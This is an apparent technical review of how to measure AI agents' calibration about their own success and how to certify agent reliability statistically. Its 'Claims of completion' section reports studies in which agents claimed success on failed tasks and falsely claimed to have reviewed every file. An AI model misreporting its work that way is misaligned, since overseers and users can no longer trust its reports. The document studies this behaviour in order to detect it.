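An agent that can predict its own failures is valuable if someone else can take over. Statisticians have long studied selective prediction, in which a forecaster may decline to answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the idea to agents that hand a task to a stronger model partway through, and finds that the gain depends on how well calibrated the agent's forecasts of its own success are.

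If a failure costs £10 and a person can do any task correctly for £2, the agent should hand over every task on which its chance of success is below 80%. The table compares five agents that apply this rule to their own forecasts.

| Agent | Forecasts | Success rate working alone | Brier score | Tasks handed over | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | 95% on four fifths of tasks, 20% on the rest, both correct | 80% | 0.070 | 20% | £0.80 |
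| Uninformed | Always 80% | 80% | 0.160 | None | £2.00 |
| Overconfident | Always 95% | 80% | 0.183 | None | £2.00 |
| Self-doubting | Always 60% | 99% | 0.162 | All | £2.00 |
| Always failing | Always 0% | 0% | 0 | All | £2.00 |

Only the informed agent is cheaper than giving every task to a person. The self-doubting agent would cost £0.10 per task if it did the work, but its forecasts prevent it from doing any. The always-failing agent is useless but does no harm because its forecasts are honest. If it always forecast a 95% chance of success, it would cost £10 per task.

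If an agent can hand over tasks, its certificate should state both its failure rate on the tasks it keeps and the share it hands over, because an agent that hands over everything never fails. To rule out a 10% failure rate on the kept tasks, the agent must complete 29 of them without a failure. If it hands over a fifth of its tasks, the test needs about 36 tasks in total.

The usefulness of such a certificate depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear engineers often build in safe modes, which take over when uncertainty passes a threshold. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable if it works alone. To be useful, the agent's forecast must also drop before it does something harmful, such as deleting a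 database.

### How well agents forecast their success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. The forecaster was a second agent running on the same model. It could read the files but not run any code, so it couldn't test the solution. It made one forecast before the work began, using only the task and the existing code, and another after seeing the finished patch. In a variant of the second forecast, the researchers told it to look for bugs first. The last column below gives the Brier score each model would have got by forecasting its own success rate every time.

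| Model and success rate | Forecast made | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier | Constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| | After bug search | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| | After bug search | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
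| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| | After bug search | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

All nine sets of forecasts were too high, and all nine scored worse than the constant forecast. The errors were also lopsided, with 62% of forecasts for failed tasks putting the chance of success at 70% or more, and only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks putting it below 30%.

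Surprisingly, all three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the patch than after. In one task, on dark mode in the qutebrowser web browser, the model first forecast a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, a setting whose exact name it could not look up. After reading a plausible patch, it forecast 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a neat patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. But the evidence for a general effect is weak. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Gemini's figures are based on 22 successes.

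Asking the forecaster to look for bugs lowered the forecasts, which helps any overconfident agent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so recalibration could have had the same effect without the search. For Claude, they fell by 8 points on patches that worked and 16 on patches that failed, which suggests that the search found real bugs, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

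With one attempt per task, an evaluator can't tell a bad forecast from bad luck. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had each model attempt every task 32 times, which gives a fairly accurate success rate per task. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, with two small models on command-line tasks. Before acting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On one task about a web server's login tokens, GLM-5.2 estimated 88% and succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, also estimated 88% but never succeeded.

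On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the models became less confident, but not by enough. Qwen's success rate fell from 42% to 22%, while its average forecast fell from about 80% to 63%. GLM-5.2 forecast better than the small models, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21 on the easier set compared with their 0.30 to 0.40. But it would have scored 0.20 if it had forecast 73%, its actual success rate, on every task.

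### Do better agents forecast better?

In *Blind Spots*, the most capable model also had the best forecasts. The study by Rabanser and colleagues allows a broader check, because they asked 15 models to rate their confidence after finishing each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Calibration had improved in recent models. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same team publishes its results, describes calibration as improving and discrimination as stagnating.

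Results for individual models vary more. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of tasks, with an AUROC of 0.57 and a Brier score of 0.305. The newer GPT-5.5 completed 79.5%, with an AUROC of 0.72 and a Brier score of 0.156, slightly better than the 0.163 a constant forecast would get. But the most accurate agent on the leaderboard's GAIA table, which answers 79.2% of questions correctly, has an AUROC of 0.57, so its confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

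Across the 15 agents in that table, those with higher accuracy tend to have better Brier scores (correlation 0.77). The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is −0.32, which is indistinguishable from zero with 15 agents, so the table gives only limited support to the premise that good scores indicate good performance. The Brier correlation probably arises because most of the agents are overconfident, and overconfidence worsens the score less when an agent usually succeeds. An agent that states 90% on every task has an expected Brier score of 0.81 − 0.8p, where p is its success rate. It would score 0.18 with the highest accuracy in the table and 0.71 with the lowest, although its forecasts don't distinguish between tasks in either case.

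This relation would disappear if developers fixed the overconfidence. A calibrated agent with success rate p that can't tell which tasks it will complete has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worst at a success rate of 50% and equally good at 10% and 90%. On GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents have worse Brier scores than they would get by forecasting their own overall success rate for every task, and one roughly ties. Only two, including GPT-5.5, do better.

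Faulty benchmarks can make agents look more overconfident than they are, because an agent that correctly reports solving a task may still be marked wrong. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, predictability improved more than any other aspect of reliability.

Simpler questions give similar results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to rank the answers by confidence. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same clean questions and spread its confidence more widely.

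### Claims of completion

Most users never ask an agent for a probability. They read its final message, which either reports success or doesn't. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) checked these reports for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, or 80.3%. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent never used its explicit option to declare failure in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run it detected the problem at least briefly, writing "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", but then reported the task as done.

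The agent claimed success 331 times, and 267 of these claims (80.7%) were true. For a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 44.9% of such claims were true. The stronger agent's claims are more likely to be true, but they carry almost no information. It solved 80.3% of the tasks overall, so a claim of success raises the estimated chance that it solved a task by only 0.4 percentage points. UI-TARS solved 32.1% of the tasks, so its claims raise the estimate by almost 13 points. Scored as a forecast, the stronger agent's claim has an AUROC of about 0.51.

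Agents also misreport how much of a task they completed. The Tara Research Team, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a set. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read them all. In 80.4% of those runs, its final message either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. The team had also planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a full review overlooked them about 1.8 times as often as agents that really had read everything. This kind of claim is easy to check because a program can compare the list of files with the agent's log without judging the quality of the review.

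### How early forecasts become informative

To shorten test runs, an evaluator needs forecasts that are informative well before the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early agents' forecasts become informative during web research. They gave five open-weight models 646 hard questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step.

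The average AUROC over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.85 at the last step, but no more than 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Other signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, did no better. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. The agents were also badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 77% halfway through and a success rate of 31%.

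Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of search direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, then for headmasters whose students won Nobel prizes, with 60%. It found the man only after combining the two clues. Its early confidence figures were for searches it soon abandoned. Such switches occurred in 87% of BrowseComp runs, which averaged 8.5 of them. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before a run's last switch, but had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

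This explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. The steps after the last switch are also the nearest to the end, when the agent has usually found a candidate answer and begun to check it. Confidence could become informative for that reason even if earlier switches did no harm.

Results from another kind of task give some independent support. Terminal commands change files, which makes it harder to abandon one approach and start again, and agents switch approaches less often in terminal tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had halfway AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78. Early forecasts may therefore be more useful in coding than in research, although the two kinds of task differ in many other ways.

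An agent's forecasts can have a low AUROC halfway through a task even if the agent judges its own chances well. The result may still depend on which pages the agent happens to find next, and then even a perfect forecaster couldn't separate successes from failures. To tell whether the agent is ignorant or the outcome is really uncertain, an evaluator would have to compare the halfway forecasts with success rates measured by continuing the task from that point many times. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) provides some evidence of ignorance, since signals read from inside the models predicted success better than the models' output probabilities in all nine settings.

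Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps in each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%. Its success rate was 27%, so well-calibrated forecasts would have averaged 27% at all three points. The drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), so a falling forecast did not signal failure. By the 75% point, Claude had gone from overconfident to underconfident without getting better at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

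The two studies also had different results for finished work. In *Last Step Matters*, agents' final forecasts separated their successes from their failures well, but the forecasters that reviewed finished patches for Kaddour and colleagues did barely better than chance. The studies used different models and tasks, and their forecasters had different information. An agent that has spent 30 steps on a question can base its forecast on whether it found a source that confirms the answer, while the forecasters in the coding study had to judge a patch that someone else had written and that they couldn't run. An evaluator who wants useful forecasts should probably get them from the agent that did the work.

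A good forecast at the end of a run may be enough to decide which tasks to hand to a person. Li, Yu and colleagues flagged every run with a final confidence below 80% as a failure. On average, 95% of the flagged runs had failed, and they made up 46% of all failures. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Applied halfway through each run, the 90% threshold flagged nearly every run, and only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. The researchers also used the forecasts to decide when the agent should try again. With a similar number of steps, restarting after a run that ended with low confidence gave higher accuracy than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the run.

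### Training an agent to foresee its failures

Developers can also train agents to forecast better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state at every step the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The agent attempted each task six times. For each forecast, it received a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the forecast and Y is the outcome of that attempt. It received a separate reward for succeeding, so it had little reason to fail on purpose, and its success rate stayed at about 20%.

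Forecasts can have a high AUROC for several reasons, and Hathidara's main contribution is a way to separate them. The first is task difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a success rate of 80% and the other half 20%. An agent that recognises the two kinds and states the right rate has an AUROC of 0.80 over all attempts. But if it attempts the same task twice and succeeds only once, its two forecasts are identical, so they don't distinguish the success from the failure. Comparing only attempts at the same task gives the within-task AUROC, which is 0.50 for this agent. The between-task AUROC replaces each forecast with the average for its task, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks.

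Run length also affects AUROC. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, failed runs were roughly four times as long as successful ones, so most late steps came from failed runs. An agent that lowered its forecast a little at each step would get a high AUROC without assessing its work at all. Long runs are more likely to fail, so such forecasts aren't wrong, but an evaluator can get the same information by counting steps. Hathidara therefore also compares forecasts made at the same step of different attempts, and reports results for the first three steps alone, where counting steps is useless.

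In a first experiment that trained the model on recorded runs, its forecasts often did worse than this baseline, which used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Untrained forecasts | Trained forecasts | Step number and output length | Trained forecasts, with both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
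| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The last column shows the AUROC after Hathidara statistically removed whatever the step number and output length could explain. The same adjustment left the untrained forecasts close to chance, so training added some information beyond those two factors. The choice of reward had little effect on ranking. Even a reward based on the absolute error, which encourages exaggerated forecasts, gave an AUROC of 0.84 on WebShop, compared with 0.86 for the Brier reward.

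In a second experiment, the agent trained on live runs in ALFWorld with four variants of the reward. It attempted each task several times, which allowed the full separation.

| AUROC in ALFWorld | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
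| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

With training, the agent became better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The between-task gain was clearly above zero for only one of the four variants. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did improve the within-task AUROC, by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole runs.

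Calibration improved much more, but mostly because the agent learned that it usually fails. Over all steps, the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 5.7% would have scored 0.054. In the first three steps, the trained forecasts did slightly better than a constant forecast, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157 compared with 0.161.

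An agent that knows only which tasks are too hard can decide before it starts whether to hand a task to a person, but not whether to abandon one attempt and try again. There is little evidence on whether agents can tell successful attempts from failing ones at the same task. The ALFWorld comparison of trained and untrained agents includes only 7 to 13 tasks for each reward variant, because it counts only tasks at which both agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

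## How many independent observations one episode contains

Suppose a developer runs an agent for 40 episodes of 25 steps each. At every step, the agent states the probability that the episode will succeed and the probability that its next command will work. The log contains 1,000 forecasts of each kind. If the forecasts of either kind were independent and each was as informative as an episode's outcome, 40 episodes would support a certificate that normally requires 1,000 episodes.

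The 1,000 outcome forecasts, 25 per episode, come with only 40 outcomes. If 36 of the 40 episodes succeed, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or 4.7 percentage points. A developer who copies each outcome onto all 25 forecasts and treats them as separate observations will get 0.95 points, a fifth of the correct value. The forecasts can still reduce the variance of the estimate if they predict outcomes well.

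*A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026), a study of methods for debugging agents, used 3,456,000 simulated episodes but based its safety statistics on 20 clusters of related cases, explaining that an episode in its simulator is "not an independent statistical unit".

### Correlated steps

Step forecasts are more useful because each has its own result. But results within an episode tend to be similar, as they would have been in the OpenHands agent's repeated tests of one edit.

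Suppose an episode gives m observations, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average,

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance for m independent observations. Statisticians call the second the design effect, a term from survey research, where members of one household often give similar answers. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 steps and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 step forecasts is about 172.

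| Correlation between steps | 40 episodes of 25 steps | 40 episodes of 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 455 | 672 |
| 0.2 | 172 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 79 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, making the episodes four times as long adds only 20 effective observations in total. An episode of any length provides at most 1/ρ effective observations, which is 5 here. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated continuations from one saved state and finds that, at the same correlation, 500 continuations are equivalent to only about 5 independent ones. Emadi chose 0.2 as an illustration, so an evaluator has to estimate the correlation for a real agent from that agent's logs.

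The formula also holds when some pairs of steps are more correlated than others, with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs. Long episodes contain more effective observations if distant steps are only weakly correlated. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5, and it halves with each additional step between them, the 40 episodes contain about 352 effective observations at 25 steps each and 1,351 at 100. The cap of 1/ρ matters most when something affects a whole episode, such as an instruction that the agent misread at the start.

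Accurate forecasts of the next step are an exception because their errors are uncorrelated, so Dawid and Vovk's tests need no correction. Errors become correlated when a forecaster is wrong in the same way throughout an episode, for example because it has misunderstood a library and is overconfident about every command that uses it. The design effect therefore matters when an evaluator measures how wrong a forecaster is or how often its steps succeed.

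An evaluator can also avoid estimating ρ by averaging the step scores within each episode. The spread of the 40 averages gives a standard error that accounts for any correlation between steps in the same episode. This still requires the episodes to be independent of each other.

### How many forecasts it takes to detect a bad forecaster

Even 172 effective observations may not be enough to show that a forecaster is off by 10 percentage points. Suppose commands work with probability p and the agent's forecasts are off by δ, so that it states p − δ. An evaluator can compare its Brier score with that of a reference forecaster who states p. For one command with result y, the difference between the two penalties is

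(p − δ − y)² − (p − y)² = δ² + 2δ(y − p).

The second term averages zero, so the mean difference is δ². Only y is random, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the difference has a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1 − p)). When δ is small, the mean is much smaller than the standard deviation.

To find the difference with 80% probability, while wrongly reporting one at most 5% of the time, the evaluator needs the mean to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors above zero. The required number of independent forecasts is therefore

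n = 2.487² × 4p(1 − p)/δ².

If commands work 90% of the time and the agent states 80%, detecting the error takes about 223 independent forecasts. At 4.3 effective observations per episode, that is roughly 52 episodes. For comparison, 59 episodes without a failure would rule out a 5% failure rate directly. Halving the error quadruples the number of forecasts needed, so detecting an error of 5 points takes 891 independent forecasts, or about 207 episodes.

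An evaluator can detect some errors with fewer forecasts by testing directly whether the agent's forecast of 80% could be right. Comparing the two scores tests whether the true probability is above 85%, the midpoint between 80% and 90%. The true probability, 90%, is only 5 points from that midpoint but 10 points from 80%, so the direct test needs only about 83 independent forecasts. However, the direct test adds up the differences between results and forecasts, so it can miss an agent that is overconfident about difficult commands and underconfident about easy ones. Comparing scores would detect both errors if the evaluator has a reference forecaster that avoids them.

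### Counting clean steps

An evaluator could ignore the forecasts and count failed steps. Suppose that any failed step ruins the episode, steps fail independently with the same probability, and all 40 episodes are free of failures. With no failures in 1,000 steps, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, per step. Counting episodes instead gives a bound of 3/40, or 7.5%, per episode, so the steps seem to provide much stronger evidence.

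A 25-step episode has 25 chances to fail. In general, n clean episodes of k steps each bound the failure rate per step by 3/(nk). Multiplying by k bounds the failure rate per episode by 3/n, the same bound we get by counting only episodes.

The two results agree exactly. Let s be the 95% upper confidence bound on the step failure rate after n clean episodes of k steps each. Then (1 − s)^(nk) = 0.05. At that rate, an episode succeeds with probability (1 − s)^k = 0.05^(1/n), which does not depend on k. For 40 episodes, both methods give an upper bound of 7.2% on the episode failure rate. Dividing every step into ten smaller ones would give 10,000 clean steps but the same bound.

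This happens because "every step was clean" and "the episode was clean" describe the same event, so the step record adds no information to the outcome. A small failure rate per step can also be falsely reassuring. In Emadi's example, a process has 100 steps that are each correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but the whole process is correct only 37% of the time.

### Where steps can add information

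Steps can add information when they reveal something the outcome doesn't, such as a serious mistake from which the agent recovers (deleting a file and then restoring it, for example). Suppose all failures begin with a serious mistake, and one in ten episodes with such a mistake ends in failure. If 40 observed episodes contain no serious mistake, then at 95% confidence, fewer than 7.2% of all episodes contain one and fewer than 0.72% fail. Reaching that bound from outcomes alone would take more than 400 episodes without a failure.

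The saving depends on knowing what share of episodes with serious mistakes end in failure. If the developer has seen only ten such episodes, one of which failed, the true share could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the guaranteed confidence falls to 90% because two separate estimates could now be wrong. The agent must also make serious mistakes rarely enough to complete the 40 episodes without one.

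Measuring how close an agent came to failing can reduce the number of episodes needed even further. Suppose the agent has to finish a task within 30 minutes and its finishing times follow a bell curve. To estimate a late-finish rate of 1%, an evaluator who uses the actual times needs about a quarter as many episodes as one who only counts late finishes. For a rate of 0.1%, the fraction is about one fifteenth. The evaluator needs fewer episodes because ordinary runs are enough to estimate the centre and width of the curve, which determine how often rare delays occur. If most late finishes have a separate cause, such as a login page that appears once in 1,000 runs, the ordinary runs give no information about them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a continuous measure in place of pass or fail for coding agents, although it concentrates on one task, which each combination of agent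 and model attempted 52 times.

Evidence about a step can also be reused in other tasks that include it. The 1,000 clean steps from 40 long episodes might include searching a repository, editing a file and running tests. If a new task consists of five steps of these kinds, and they fail no more often there, the new task's failure rate is below 1.5%, the same bound that 200 clean episodes of it would give. The developer gains nothing on the original 25-step tasks, but doesn't have to start again on the new one. The assumption that steps are as reliable in the new task is hard to justify, because an edit may be much harder in an unfamiliar codebase.

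Evaluators can also run fewer steps by choosing where to test. Suppose 24 of an episode's 25 steps are routine commands that other tests have already covered, and only the edit is uncertain. Running 59 full episodes takes 1,475 steps. Testing the edit 59 times from saved states takes 59 steps, plus the work of preparing the states and checking the edits. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a related result about certifying that an agent will rarely complete a dangerous task. As the risk approaches zero, the most efficient test divides nearly all its runs equally among the milestones in stretches that the agent is unlikely to get through within its budget. Their calculation leaves out the work of preparing the states.

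In that setting, an agent has to pass every milestone to complete a dangerous task, so small stage probabilities multiply and the product quickly becomes tiny. Reliability testing is different because a useful task can fail at any step, so small failure probabilities add up. Testing stages separately can therefore give much stronger bounds on rare successes than on rare failures.

### The best version of outcome testing

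Anyone who claims that intermediate evidence saves episodes should compare it with an efficient outcome test. Many outcome tests fix the number of episodes in advance, which wastes episodes when the answer becomes clear early. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative in which the tester decides after each observation whether to continue.

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a success rate of 95% from one of 90%, with a 5% chance of error either way. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 291 episodes. Wald's test keeps a running total that measures how much better 95% explains the results than 90% does.

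1. Each success adds ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054.
2. Each failure subtracts ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693.
3. The agent passes if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and fails if it reaches −2.94.

An agent that never fails passes after 55 episodes, and each failure means it needs about 13 more successes to pass. Five failures in the first 14 episodes end the test.

If the agent's true success rate is 95%, the total rises by an average of 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.0167, per episode. It ends at 2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average final value is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0167 gives an average test length of about 159 episodes, 45% fewer than the fixed design. This calculation ignores the small amount by which the total overshoots a limit.

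| True success rate | Average episodes, Wald's test | Fixed design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 128 | 291 |
| 92.8% | 231 | 291 |
| 95% | 159 | 291 |
| 99% | 63 | 291 |

The test takes longest for an agent between the two rates, and a single test can run well past 291 episodes, so a developer may want to set a maximum and account for it when calculating the error rates. Running many episodes in parallel also reduces the saving, because some will already be under way when the test reaches a decision. But for independent episodes, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates has a lower average length at either 90% or 95%. A method based on intermediate predictions that needed 160 episodes would use far fewer than the fixed design, but no fewer than Wald's test needs on average when the true rate is 95%.

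### New tasks and repeated runs

All these figures assume independent episodes, but two runs of the same task often end the same way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is high when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks, or when the agent behaves consistently.

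The design effect applies here too, with tasks in place of episodes and runs in place of steps. In the notation of Milletarì and Kundu, with τ² for the variance between tasks and q for the average variance within them, two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ = τ²/(τ² + q). If s is the overall success rate, their formula for M tasks with N runs each becomes

(s(1 − s)/(NM)) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

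By this measure, the 400 runs in their simulated example, 20 for each of 20 tasks, were worth only about 47 independent ones.

The right standard error depends on what the developer wants to know. In that example, random variation between runs of the same task contributed a standard error of only 0.020, which applies when predicting how the agent would do on the same 20 tasks again. Most certificates concern tasks the agent hasn't seen, so they need the full standard error of 0.073. Milletarì and Kundu add that their calculation treats the benchmark's tasks as random draws from the work of interest, and more attempts cannot correct for an unrepresentative selection.

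Real agents can be very consistent when they repeat a task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. Variation within tasks was 34% of the variance that independent runs would have shown, which implies a correlation of about 0.66 between runs of the same task. The 1,024 runs therefore gave as much information about performance on new tasks as about 182 independent runs would have. Unlimited repeats of the same tasks would have raised that number to only 194.

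The same consistency makes it easier to compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks. With 512 runs per version, the difference between their success rates had a standard deviation of 1.44 percentage points. If all the runs had been independent, it would have been about 2.5 points.

*EVA-Bench* (2026) found the opposite for voice agents, with more variation between repeated trials than between scenarios on all nine measures. For task completion, differences between scenarios accounted for 27% to 31% of the variance, depending on the model. With a correlation of 0.3, eight runs of one scenario give about as much information as 2.6 independent runs, compared with 1.4 for the coding agent. Repeating scenarios is therefore more useful for voice agents, although a new scenario still gives more information about general performance than another run of an old one.

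Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, divided the variance in a larger and more varied set of 29,923 runs by 54 models on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They repeated the analysis many times, each time leaving out one combination of benchmark and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The average shares were as follows.

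| Source of variation | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks within a benchmark | 33% |
| Benchmarks | 26% |
| Residual | 24% |
| Scaffolds succeeding on different tasks | 5% |
| Models | 3% |
| All other sources | 9% |

The residual combines luck with any consistent failure of a particular model and scaffold on a particular task. The analysis can't separate the two because the leaderboard rarely repeats a run with the same model, scaffold and task. Certification requires separating them, because repeated runs would average out bad luck but not a consistent failure.

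Because the share for benchmarks is large, a success rate from one benchmark is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding tasks of the same kind can help much less. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the ranking depends heavily on the scaffold.

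A developer who certifies one fixed combination of model and scaffold avoids that problem. Rankings of fixed combinations had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. However, the certificate then covers only that combination. A reliable ranking is also not enough, because a certificate gives an absolute success rate, and Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. If one test happens to contain easier tasks, every agent's success rate goes up, even if their order stays the same.

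### What theory says about feedback on steps

Researchers have studied the related question of whether agents learn more in training from feedback on every step than from feedback on the final result. The theoretical results seem to conflict, but they rest on different assumptions.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from step feedback, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The method starts with runs for which only the total reward is known. It finds step rewards whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, then trains the agent as if someone had supplied those rewards. The proof makes four main assumptions.

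- The current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.
- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates that the method considers.
- The recorded runs cover each combination of state and action that the new agent will use reasonably often.

The last assumption is much weaker than requiring the records to contain the new agent's complete runs. Suppose each of 25 steps has two possible actions, the recorded agent chose between them at random, and the new agent always takes the first. The new agent then takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded agent did, but it produces its complete run about 34 million times as often. Jia and colleagues show that the relevant factor is the per-step factor of two.

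This advantage largely disappears if the state includes the entire history, as it does for a language model that reads everything written so far. Jia and colleagues note that covering the states then means covering whole runs. This applies to many agents, because each action they take depends on the full log.

The theorem also doesn't rule out savings that would matter a great deal to an evaluator. Its error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5, so the number of runs needed for a given error bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, a factor of 15,625 for 25 steps. This is an upper limit, and real problems may need far fewer runs. But because the theorem doesn't account for factors of this size, it can't show whether step feedback would reduce 2,995 episodes to 100.

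Emadi reaches a more favourable conclusion about step feedback by asking how well outcomes reveal a fault at one particular step. Suppose a fault changes the state of the task, and each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between faulty and normal runs. If the initial difference is Δ² and there are d steps left, identifying the fault from outcomes requires at least

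n = (1 − ε)²/(η^d × Δ²)

episodes, where ε is the sum of the two error probabilities, for missing a real fault and for reporting one that isn't there. The required number grows exponentially with the distance to the outcome. Checking the state partway through shortens that distance, so what matters is the longest stretch without a check. If every step blurs the difference equally, the best schedule spaces the checks evenly.

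The table applies this formula to a 25-step episode with Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. Four evenly spaced checks reduce the longest unchecked stretch from 25 steps to 5.

| Difference preserved per step | Minimum episodes, outcome only | Minimum episodes, four checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 113 | 14 |
| 70% | about 60,400 | 49 |

These savings depend on η, which an evaluator would have to estimate, for example by continuing runs from different points and measuring how much the results overlap. Emadi also assumes that the states can be grouped so that the current group is enough to predict the next, that the fault affects only one step, and that all later steps work the same way with or without it. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues because, as Emadi explains, their coverage assumption fails in this setting, where the mismatch between recorded and new runs grows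 exponentially with length.

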